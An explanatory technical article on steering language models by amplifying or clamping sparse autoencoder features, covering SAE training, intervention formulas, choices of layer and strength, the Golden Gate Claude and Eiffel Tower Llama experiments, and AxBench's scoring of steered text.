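# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features

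## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what steering with one means

Steering a language model means influencing its output towards a chosen concept. Users ordinarily do this with a prompt, such as "Write a poem about baseball". Researchers can also do it by changing the numbers the model computes on the way from the prompt to the next word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps them decide which numbers to change. It is a small neural network, separate from the language model, that splits the model's internal state into a very large set of directions, called features. Many features appear to stand for something a person can name, such as a bridge, a programming error or flattery. Amplifying a feature while the model writes can bring its concept into the text, but it can also reduce the text to a single repeated word. Much of the research since 2024 has been about why some features steer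 well and others do not.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model does not operate on words directly. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole string $s$ as the product of these single steps:

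$$p(s) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i})$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before position $i$. One consequence for steering is that errors can compound, since each token the steered model produces becomes part of the input for the next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks called layers. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google used in many steering experiments, has 26 layers in its 2-billion-parameter version and 42 in its 9-billion-parameter version. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. Inside a layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Information flows only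 forwards along the text. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model's internal state cannot yet distinguish the two meanings, because the words that show which one is meant come later.

The residual stream is an obvious place to intervene. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, so a change there reaches every later layer. For the same reason, errors there do more damage. Replacing the residual stream with an SAE's approximation worsened the model's predictions more than doing the same to the output of a single attention or MLP layer.

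### How the autoencoder splits the vector

The network's individual units, its neurons, are a poor guide to what the vector contains, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others. This explanation assumes that concepts are directions, which Jørgensen and Hansen call somewhat contested. If the assumption holds, one should look for directions rather than study individual neurons.

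An SAE searches for such directions. Given an activation vector $x$ from the language model, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

For each feature $i$, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, adds a constant and passes the result through a function $\sigma$ that sets low values to zero. The output is the feature's activation $f_i(x)$, which measures how strongly the feature is present at that token. The decoder then approximates the original vector by multiplying each activation by that feature's decoder direction $d_i$ and adding up the results, together with a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. If a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has an activation of 3, the decoder adds three times that feature's direction to the sum.

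Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction loss, and it rewards accuracy. The sum multiplied by $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty, which charges the network for every feature it uses. Without this charge the SAE could rebuild each vector from thousands of features at once, and there would be little reason for any single one to match a recognisable concept. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, the length of the decoder direction, closes a loophole: the network could otherwise make every activation tiny and every direction long, and so escape the penalty with the same reconstruction.

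SAEs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest of the sparsity to the penalty.
- JumpReLU sets to zero everything below a positive threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets all others to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The rest is reconstruction error, and anyone who steers through an SAE has to decide what to do with it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, so its size overstates how many features it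 used. In a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the features were not simply copies of individual neurons.

Each feature therefore has two sets of weights, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, and steering uses the decoder's. Jørgensen and Hansen explain this choice by what each set does. The encoder weights detect the feature, and because good detection may require correcting for other things in the vector, they need not give a clean picture of the feature itself. The decoder direction is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. A feature that is good at detecting a concept may not have a decoder direction that is good at producing it, and the dispute over how to choose features for steering arises from this difference.

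### Where a feature's label comes from

Training yields numbered directions without names. To name them, researchers run a large body of text through the language model, collect the passages on which a given feature is most active, and have a second language model briefly describe what these passages share. Neuronpedia, a public website, offers such automatic labels and dashboards for browsing the features.

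Templeton and colleagues tested labels of this kind in two ways. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use them to predict activations on text it had not seen. By this measure, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. They also had the model grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features with simple meanings, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the descriptions closely, but weak ones matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had more trouble determining whether a feature is active on all the text that its description covers.

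Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the concepts for *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares steering methods, from Neuronpedia's labels, and found that these labels often skewed towards particular tokens and lost more abstract meanings. A more basic problem for steering is that a label describes only the input text on which a feature is active. It can be written without changing the feature and looking at what the model then writes. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that such explanations can fail to predict what steering does.

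### The logit lens

A quick way to get some information about the output side is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. At the end of its computation a transformer normalises the final residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from somewhere else in the network. Applied to a feature's decoder direction, it reads

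$$\ell(f_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\, \mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

where LN is the final normalisation. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the direction points to. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, keep the top 20 for each feature. For one feature at layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model the list begins with variants of "hair", and for one at layer 8 it begins with variants of "primary".

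The calculation needs only the weights, with no text or run of the model, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output. A direction from layer 8 still has to pass through all the later layers, which may change it completely. For this reason, the lens is reputed to be unreadable in early layers, although Arad and colleagues found many early features with coherent token lists. Such a list is best treated as a guess about what a feature will promote, to be checked by steering with it.

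### From steering vectors to Golden Gate Claude

Researchers steered language models through their activations before they used SAEs to do it. In 2023, Turner and colleagues, Rimsky and colleagues and several other groups published work on steering vectors. To build one, a researcher typically runs the model on contrasting prompts, such as some it refuses and some it answers, and derives a direction from the difference in activations. Adding this direction during generation pushes the model towards one of the two behaviours. The researcher has to choose the concept beforehand and collect labelled examples of it. An SAE learns its directions from unlabelled text, so a researcher can look for the concept afterwards among the learned features. O'Brien and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that feature steering, unlike vector steering, doesn't need labelled contrasting prompts.

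In October 2023 Anthropic showed that the approach worked on a toy model with a single layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, reported that it also worked on a large model, and included steering among its tests. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which means they held its activation at a fixed value, here ten times its normal maximum. The model began to identify itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, Claude would normally answer a question about its physical form by saying that it was an AI model and had none, but with the feature amplified it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The experiments also covered more abstract features, such as one for errors in code. Raising that feature led the model to produce an error message for a program without a bug. Clamping it far below zero led the model, when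 given a program with a typo, to produce the output the program would have had without the typo.

Within days, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up, the demonstration that made feature steering widely known. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with a tale about a car longing to cross it. The programmer Simon Willison reported in his *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", because of the bird's striking orange colour.

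Anthropic stressed that this involved no hidden instruction or retraining, and called it a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The experiments are strong evidence of cause and effect. The researchers had interpreted the feature only from texts on which it was active, and then intervened where it was inactive, so the result could easily have contradicted the label. The experiments are much weaker evidence about features in general, because Templeton and colleagues had picked these examples for their straightforward interpretations and said that they were not representative. "Surgical" also describes the intervention better than its results, since by Anthropic's own account the model mentioned the bridge in reply to almost any query, even when it was irrelevant.

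### What counts as successful steering

Mentioning the concept is clearly not enough. Arad and colleagues require that steering preserve the quality and coherence of the text, and describe the aim as a minimal change to the model's computation. Wu and colleagues ask for three things, and most later experiments have followed them:

- the target concept appears in the response;
- the response still does what the instruction asked;
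- the text remains fluent.

If someone asks for a soup recipe, a steered response would pass if it gave a recipe, mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge and was readable. A fluent essay about the bridge would fail because it doesn't give a recipe, and so would the word "bridge" repeated fifty times. These three criteria don't include truth, so a model that is asked what it looks like and claims in good English to be a bridge may do well on all of them. Damage to accuracy or to unrelated behaviour needs separate tests.

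Whether a method is any good also depends on what else could do the job. Three alternatives serve as the usual comparisons:

- Prompting puts a request for the concept into the model's input.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning, which trains a small number of additional weights on example responses that contain the concept.
- Difference in means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations.

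Prompting is the most demanding comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that it can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions, but they accept that it matters a great deal for most practical purposes. A comparison with difference in means is more informative about SAEs themselves. Both methods can steer by adding a single vector to the residual stream, so a gap between them reflects the quality of the direction. Difference in means needs labelled data, though. Wu and colleagues gave it 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The basic SAE method needs no labelled examples, but someone still has to pick the right feature out of thousands.

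### The SAEs that most experiments use

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat the bridge experiment. Most later work relies on SAEs that other organisations have released for open models. The most common choice is Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, on every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and on selected layers of the 27-billion one. Dictionary sizes range from about 16,000 to about 1 million features. Most of these SAEs were trained on the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, whereas steering experiments often use the instruction-tuned versions. Wu and colleagues had no SAE for the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter model, so they used the base model's, as is common practice.

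*Llama Scope* (2024) is a suite of 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The interpretability company Goodfire has released one SAE for the instruction-tuned version of that model and another for Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B SAE reads layer 50 and has about 121 features active at a time. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) extended the open tools to the whole Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

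## Applying a feature: adding or clamping, where, and how strongly

A researcher who has picked a feature still has to decide how to raise it while the model runs. Experimenters have edited the residual stream in different ways, at different layers and token positions, and at very different strengths. These choices affect the results considerably. For example, when Wu and colleagues clamped features instead of adding the features' directions, the average SAE score on AxBench fell by almost half.

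### Adding the decoder direction

The simplest method adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Here $x'$ is the edited vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Decoder directions usually have length 1, in which case $\alpha$ is also the length of the push. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept.

Wu and colleagues used this method for their main results. It uses only one vector from the SAE, so it doesn't need the encoder once someone has chosen the feature. The rest of $x$ stays the same, including whatever the SAE would have failed to reconstruct. However, the method adds the same amount at every token, whether or not the text is already about the concept. If the model has just written "Eiffel", an Eiffel Tower feature may already be strongly active, and the method still adds the full amount.

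### Clamping the feature and restoring the error

Clamping fixes the activation that the feature ends up with, and lets the size of the push vary. Jørgensen and Hansen, who follow the procedure of Templeton and colleagues, do it in four steps:

1. Encode $x$ to obtain the feature activations $f(x)$.
2. Decode them to get the approximation $\hat{x}$, and compute the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
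3. Replace the activation $f_i(x)$ of the chosen feature with a fixed value $c$.
4. Decode the edited activations and add $e$ to the result.

Moving one activation from $f_i(x)$ to $c$ changes the decoder's sum by $(c - f_i(x))\, d_i$ and nothing else. The whole procedure therefore reduces to

$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i + e = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The approximation and the error add up to the original vector, so the SAE's inaccuracy does not damage the rest of the activation. Clamping is an addition whose size depends on how active the feature already is:

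| Activation before the edit | After adding 50 | After clamping to 50 | Change made by the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | +50 |
| 12 | 62 | 50 | +38 |
| 70 | 120 | 50 | −20 |

Clamping a feature to 50 and adding 50 to it have the same effect if the feature is inactive. If its activation is already 12, clamping raises it by 38 to 50, while adding takes it to 62. If its activation is 70, clamping lowers it to 50. These figures are the feature's coefficient in the decoder's sum. Running the encoder again on the edited vector could give a different number, because the feature's encoder weights differ from its decoder direction. Wu and colleagues also tried a minimum clamp, which raises low activations to the target and leaves higher ones alone, but it made no significant difference.

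Clamping a feature to zero removes whatever the SAE attributes to it at that token. For stronger suppression, *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on a new SAE design, describes clamping to a negative value, which an ordinary SAE never produces by itself. For difference-in-means directions, *AbsTopK* also describes removing the activation vector's entire component along the direction. Applied to a feature, this would go further than clamping to zero, since it would also delete anything that other features contribute along that direction.

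A description of clamping can leave unclear whether the edit replaces the feature's activation or the encoder's weighted sum before the zeroing step. If the weighted sum is −20, the activation is 0, so clamping the activation to 50 adds 50, while clamping the weighted sum to 50 adds 70. Wu and colleagues' published formula uses the weighted sum. If their code did too, even a low target would have produced a large edit for many inactive features. That could explain the "odd trend" they report, in which low clamping strengths affected the text much as high ones did.

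### Passing on the reconstruction without the error

Arad and colleagues also edit the activation inside the SAE, but they pass the decoder's output straight to the next layer and do not restore the error. In the notation used here, their intervention is

$$x' = \hat{x} + s\, a_{\max}\, d_i = x - e + s\, a_{\max}\, d_i$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the largest activation of any feature on the prompt and $s$ is a steering factor. Like simple addition, this raises the feature by a set amount on top of its current activation. But the model undergoes two changes at once, the push and the loss of $e$, and the loss remains even when $s$ is zero.

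An SAE's reconstruction can lose a substantial part of the activation. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations. At 35%, the missing part would typically be about 59% as long as the activation vector ($\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$), if both are measured from the average activation. When steering with an edited reconstruction, the right baseline for measuring the feature's effect is therefore text from a model that runs on the unedited reconstruction. A comparison with the untouched model would mix the feature's effect with the effect of the SAE's errors.

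### How far a push turns the vector

The effect of adding a feature's decoder direction depends on the length of the added vector relative to the residual vector. If the residual vector has length 100 and the decoder direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to it, adding 50 times the direction gives a vector of length $\sqrt{100^2 + 50^2} \approx 112$, which points $\arctan(50/100) \approx 27$ degrees away from the original. Treating the two as perpendicular is a reasonable simplification for an inactive feature, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

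The attention and MLP parts of later layers do not read the vector at this new length. Each of them works on a normalised copy, rescaled to a standard size. When normalisation shrinks the vector from 112 back to 100, the original content shrinks with it, to 100/112, or 89% of its former size. The same calculation for other strengths gives:

| Push | Turn | Length before normalisation | Original content afterwards | Steering direction afterwards |
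|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14° | 103 | 97% | 24% |
| 50 | 27° | 112 | 89% | 45% |
| 100 | 45° | 141 | 71% | 71% |
| 200 | 63° | 224 | 45% | 89% |
| 500 | 79° | 510 | 20% | 98% |

The two parts are at right angles, so the squares of the percentages in the last two columns add up to 100%, rather than the percentages themselves. With a push of 200, the later layers still receive everything the model had computed about the prompt, but at 45% of its former size and next to a steering component twice as large. Stronger pushes than this change the vector's direction less and less, as it is already close to the decoder direction whatever the prompt.

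### Choosing a layer

The length of the residual vector changes from layer to layer, so a steering strength that suits one layer may not suit another. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration with an open model and measured these lengths in Llama 3.1 8B on the opening lines of *Moby Dick*. They grew roughly in proportion to the layer number, so an added vector half as long as the residual vector at layer 8 would be only about a quarter as long as the residual vector at layer 16.

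Most experimenters steer in the middle of the model, as Templeton and colleagues did, or somewhat later. The usual reason, as Louapre explains, is that early features tend to respond to particular input tokens and late features tend to be active when the model is about to write particular tokens, while the features in between are more likely to represent abstract concepts. Wu and colleagues steered at layers 10 and 20 (of 26) in the smaller Gemma 2 model, and at layers 20 and 31 (of 42) in the larger one. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of the larger model, then tested it on layer 17, which they had not used for any tuning.

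Results conflict on which of these depths is best. In both of Wu and colleagues' models, SAE steering scored slightly higher at the earlier layer (0.177 against 0.151 out of 2 in the smaller model, and 0.191 against 0.140 in the larger one). Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the larger model and, before applying their own feature selection, got a higher score at the later layer (0.387 at layer 31 against 0.293 at layer 20). They argue that late features act more directly on the output. The choice also often depends on which layers have SAEs. Louapre, for example, had them for only seven of Llama's 32 layers.

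Experimenters can also edit MLP outputs instead of editing the residual stream directly. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, steered with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. In their main model, Llama 3.2 1B, this still amounts to an addition to the residual stream, because each MLP output is added to the stream. They raised many features in several layers at once, reasoning that language-specific features tend to be active together in natural text. Additions at different layers accumulate, because the stream carries each one forward to the next layer.

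### Choosing token positions

The most common choice is to steer at every position, in both the prompt and the generated text. Jørgensen and Hansen also steer at the special marker that begins every text, whereas *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) leaves that first position unchanged in all its interventions. Because information flows only forwards, the prompt can't influence the vector at the first position, but every later position can attend to it, so an edit there can affect the whole text.

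For its steering tests, *Feature Discovery Scores* changes only the last position of the prompt, because the aim is to measure the effect of a feature and not to write text with it. The experimenters push by a small amount $\varepsilon$ along the decoder direction, then by the same amount the opposite way, and compute

$$T = \frac{F(x + \varepsilon d_i) - F(x - \varepsilon d_i)}{2\varepsilon}$$

where $F$ stands for the model output of interest. They set $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of the standard deviation of the feature's score at that position. The result is a rate of change, which tells them how fast the output moves as the feature rises. Such a small push is unlikely to wreck the model's computation, but for the same reason the result may not hold for a push large enough to bring a concept into a whole answer.

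The effects of steering at all positions accumulate along the text. Each new token is steered directly and also attends to earlier tokens that were steered. Once the model starts to write about the concept, the feature may also activate without steering. Louapre suggests steering only the prompt, only the answer, or at intervals, but leaves these options for future work.

### Setting the strength

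Wu and colleagues express strength as a multiple of the feature's own maximum activation, which they look up on Neuronpedia. For a feature with a maximum of 20, a factor of 2 gives a strength of 40. They generated answers with 14 factors for each concept. In their clamping experiment, the factors were 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100. They used five of the ten instructions per concept to pick the best factor and the other five to score it. Taking the maximum from their own evaluation texts instead of Neuronpedia made little difference. The average score went from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

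A feature's maximum activation depends on the single strongest example in a body of text, which may be unusual. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of whether such methods can correct a model's errors, instead clamps a group of hazard-related features to one or two times their mean activation on true positives, cases where a real hazard had been correctly flagged. This keeps the features much closer to their usual range than the clamp used for Golden Gate Claude, which was ten times the maximum.

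Arad and colleagues recalculate the scale for each prompt. They take $a_{\max}$ from the most active feature rather than the one they are steering, so prompts that produce larger activations get stronger steering, and there is no need to know the steered feature's past maximum. In their main experiments they tried 12 factors from 0.2 to 20 and generated 20 tokens at a time. They discarded a factor as too strong if the text contained on average more than three tokens from the feature's logit-lens list. From the rest they chose the factor with the highest ratio of such tokens to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text. The best factor varied a lot between features. It was 1.6 for one that promotes words such as "crime" and "fraud", 4 for one that promotes "profile", and 6 for one that promotes "activism" and "protest".

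This way of setting the strength may partly explain why Arad and colleagues got higher scores when they repeated AxBench, even before they filtered the features. They themselves point to a different sample of instructions and the instability of using a language model as the judge. Dropping the reconstruction error should, if anything, have lowered their scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen clamp each feature to absolute values from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. They generate answers to 20 instructions at each of these 20 strengths, or 400 answers per feature. They choose the strength using part of the answers and report the score on the rest, repeating this over many different splits so that a few lucky answers have less influence. Wu and colleagues state that in AxBench they selected the best factor independently for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one value for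 all features and present their own choice of a separate strength for each feature as a departure from it. The differences are that Jørgensen and Hansen used twice as many instructions and searched in even steps.

Steering strengths given as absolute values do not carry over to other models. Louapre's figures imply that the vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B typically have a length of only about 15 to 20. Even the lowest value in Jørgensen and Hansen's search would be at least five times that length and would turn the vector by roughly 80 degrees.

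### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre's experiment, which the AI company Hugging Face published in November 2025, illustrates most of these choices with a single feature. Louapre wanted to make the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B talk obsessively about the Eiffel Tower, and searched Neuronpedia for a suitable feature. The search found one clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15, number 21576, with a maximum recorded activation of 4.77.

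Trials by hand showed that the range of useful strengths was narrow. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the user asked for ideas for starting a business, 8 had no obvious effect, but at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. These strengths are about 1.7 and 2.3 times the feature's maximum, and neither worked for both prompts. Of the 14 factors in Wu and colleagues' clamping experiment, only one, a factor of 2, lies between them. If other features have equally narrow ranges, a search with such wide gaps could easily miss the best strength.

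Louapre then tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of the three AxBench criteria. At low strengths, the steered model behaved normally and never mentioned the tower. Around a threshold, it mentioned the tower more often, but fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. Above the threshold, the output broke down into strings such as "E E E E" and no longer mentioned the tower. The best strength was about half the typical length of the layer's vectors, or twice the feature's maximum. In the worked example above, this corresponds to the push of 50 and a turn of 27 degrees.

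These proportions may also help explain a discrepancy that Louapre leaves open. Anthropic reported using 5 to 10 times the maximum activation, which for this feature would mean strengths of about 24 to 48, yet anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. If twice the maximum equals half the vector's length, then ten times the maximum is two and a half times the length, which turns the vector by 68 degrees. The bridge feature in Claude may have had a much lower maximum relative to the vectors around it. If its maximum were one twentieth of the vector's length, a tenfold clamp would again come to half the length. Outsiders cannot check this, but the possibility is a good reason not to copy a multiple of the maximum from one model to another.

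Louapre evaluated the steered model at the best strength on 400 further prompts, and it averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. When he instead used a system prompt to tell the unsteered model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response, its fluency was 1.55. The combined score for an answer is zero if any criterion is zero, and at least 1 otherwise. It averaged 1.67 for the prompted model and 0.44 for the steered one. At least 56% of the steered model's answers therefore scored zero on some criterion, even though its average on each criterion was moderate.

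At the same strength, clamping produced more references to the Eiffel Tower than addition, both in the judge's ratings and in a count of the word "Eiffel", without making the other criteria worse. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite, with averages of 0.088 for clamping and 0.165 for addition. Their gap was wide at layer 10 of the smaller Gemma model (0.063 against 0.177) and narrow at layer 31 of the larger one (0.120 against 0.140), so model size may matter. They tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, whereas Louapre tested one feature, so their result is better evidence about typical features unless their clamping formula had the problem described above.

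Louapre offers two possible reasons for the improvement. Clamping may prevent excessive activations where earlier text has already made the feature active, or it may override "suppressor" features that work against the steering. The clamping formula fits the first explanation better. An SAE activation cannot fall below zero, so clamping a feature to a given value never raises it by more than adding that value would. Clamping therefore can't counteract suppression in the same layer any better than adding can, unless Louapre's clamp replaced a number that can be negative, such as the vector's component along the decoder direction.

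Changing how the software picks tokens also improved fluency and instruction following, and the tower appeared as often as before. Louapre lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, which makes the model favour its most probable tokens more strongly, and applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Wu and colleagues had decided against a repetition penalty because it often does not resemble normal use. Part of Louapre's improvement came from this setting and not from better steering, which matters when comparing the two sets of results.

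Steering with more features helped very little. Louapre found 19 that clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower, spread over seven layers, and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Because eight strengths allow far too many combinations to try them all, he used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of the score from the trials so far and uses it to choose the next combination. Steering with two features, and then with all eight, improved fluency and instruction following somewhat but slightly reduced mentions of the tower, so the combined score barely rose. The noisy ratings may have kept the search from finding the best combination. The features may also have been redundant. Those in layers 15 and 19 shared several of their most strongly activating texts, which suggests that raising one has most of the effect of raising both. Testing this directly would require measuring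 how features in later layers respond when one or several of the Eiffel Tower features are raised, which Louapre did not do.

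## Measuring steered text: concept, instruction following and fluency

Choosing a steering strength requires a way to score the steered text. Most later experiments follow the scoring method from AxBench, which Wu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. In their results, SAE features scored far below prompting and fine-tuning, and also below difference in means. Much of the later work on choosing features responds to that result.

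### How AxBench tests a method

Wu and colleagues took their target concepts from feature labels on Neuronpedia, most of them written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. They sampled 500 labels for each of four layers, two in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. To steer toward a concept, the SAE method used the feature with that label. About two thirds of the concepts concern ordinary text, a quarter code, and the rest mathematics. Examples include "Biographical information about a person" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context".

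The trained methods also needed example responses. GPT-4o mini wrote the ones that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the ordinary ones. GPT-4o mini also wrote a prompt for each concept, with instructions to refer to the concept even where it seemed out of place. The prompting baseline put this prompt before the instruction given to Gemma.

For the steering test, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of requests to a chatbot, such as what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The steered model wrote up to 128 tokens for each instruction at every strength. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to test it, so a strength that did well by luck on the first five had no advantage in the final score. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to choose, so they were scored on one answer to each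 test instruction.

### Three ratings and their harmonic mean

GPT-4o mini also acted as the judge. It gave each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- Concept: whether the answer incorporates the concept, regardless of grammar or coherence. An awkward or minimal mention scores 1.
- Instruction: whether the answer is on the topic of the instruction, regardless of coherence or how informative it is.
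- Fluency: whether the answer reads naturally, regardless of its relevance. Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing bring the score down to 1, and incomprehensible or repetitive text scores 0.

The judge wrote a short explanation before each rating, which worked much better in trials than giving the number alone. Wu and colleagues had also tried a single overall rating, but it usually didn't reflect a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a string of fragments related to both the concept and the instruction could otherwise score well.

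The instruction rating doesn't strictly measure instruction following, since an essay on the history of soup could score 2 on a request for a soup recipe. In one of the paper's samples, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The SAE-steered model described natural selection as if it were a party, calling it "a resounding success" and praising the attendees for their enthusiasm. The judge still gave this answer 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency.

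The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its three ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$:

$$O = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

with $O = 0$ if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. The order of the ratings makes no difference, so these are all the possible kinds of result:

| Ratings | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
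| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| any 0 | 0 | up to 1.33 |

An unsteered model could score 1.33 under an ordinary average by giving a fluent, relevant answer without the concept, but the same answer scores 0 under the harmonic mean.

SAE features averaged 0.165 on AxBench because most answers failed outright on at least one criterion, rather than all being slightly poor. An answer that scores zero on any criterion gets zero overall, and every other answer scores between 1 and 2, so only about 8% to 17% of the SAE answers can have avoided a zero. For example, if one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.167.

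The order of averaging also affects the score. Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averaged over answers. Arad and colleagues, in their repeat of AxBench, first averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer has ratings of 2, 0 and 1, and another has 0, 2 and 2. Both score 0 by the first method. By the second, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 1.5, and the harmonic mean is 1.125, although neither answer was a success. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises the score most when different answers fail in different ways. This is probably one reason Arad and colleagues got higher scores than Wu and colleagues even before they filtered the features. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their SAE scores are therefore not directly comparable with the scores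 that Wu and colleagues published for other methods.

### The main results

Wu and colleagues reported these average overall scores, out of a maximum of 2:

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference in means | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
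| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) keeps the model's weights fixed and learns an edit to its internal vectors from examples that contain the concept. Prompting scored about as well as LoReFT in the smaller model and much higher in the larger one. SAE features had similar scores in the two models. Selecting the feature by AUROC instead of by its label did not improve the score, which was 0.157.

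Difference in means beat SAE features mainly at the earlier layer of each model, and the gap at the later layers was small. When Wu and colleagues compared the two methods concept by concept, difference in means had a modest advantage, winning 58.7% of the comparisons with ties counted as half a win. SAE features did better than several other ways of finding a direction, such as using the weights of a linear classifier (0.098).

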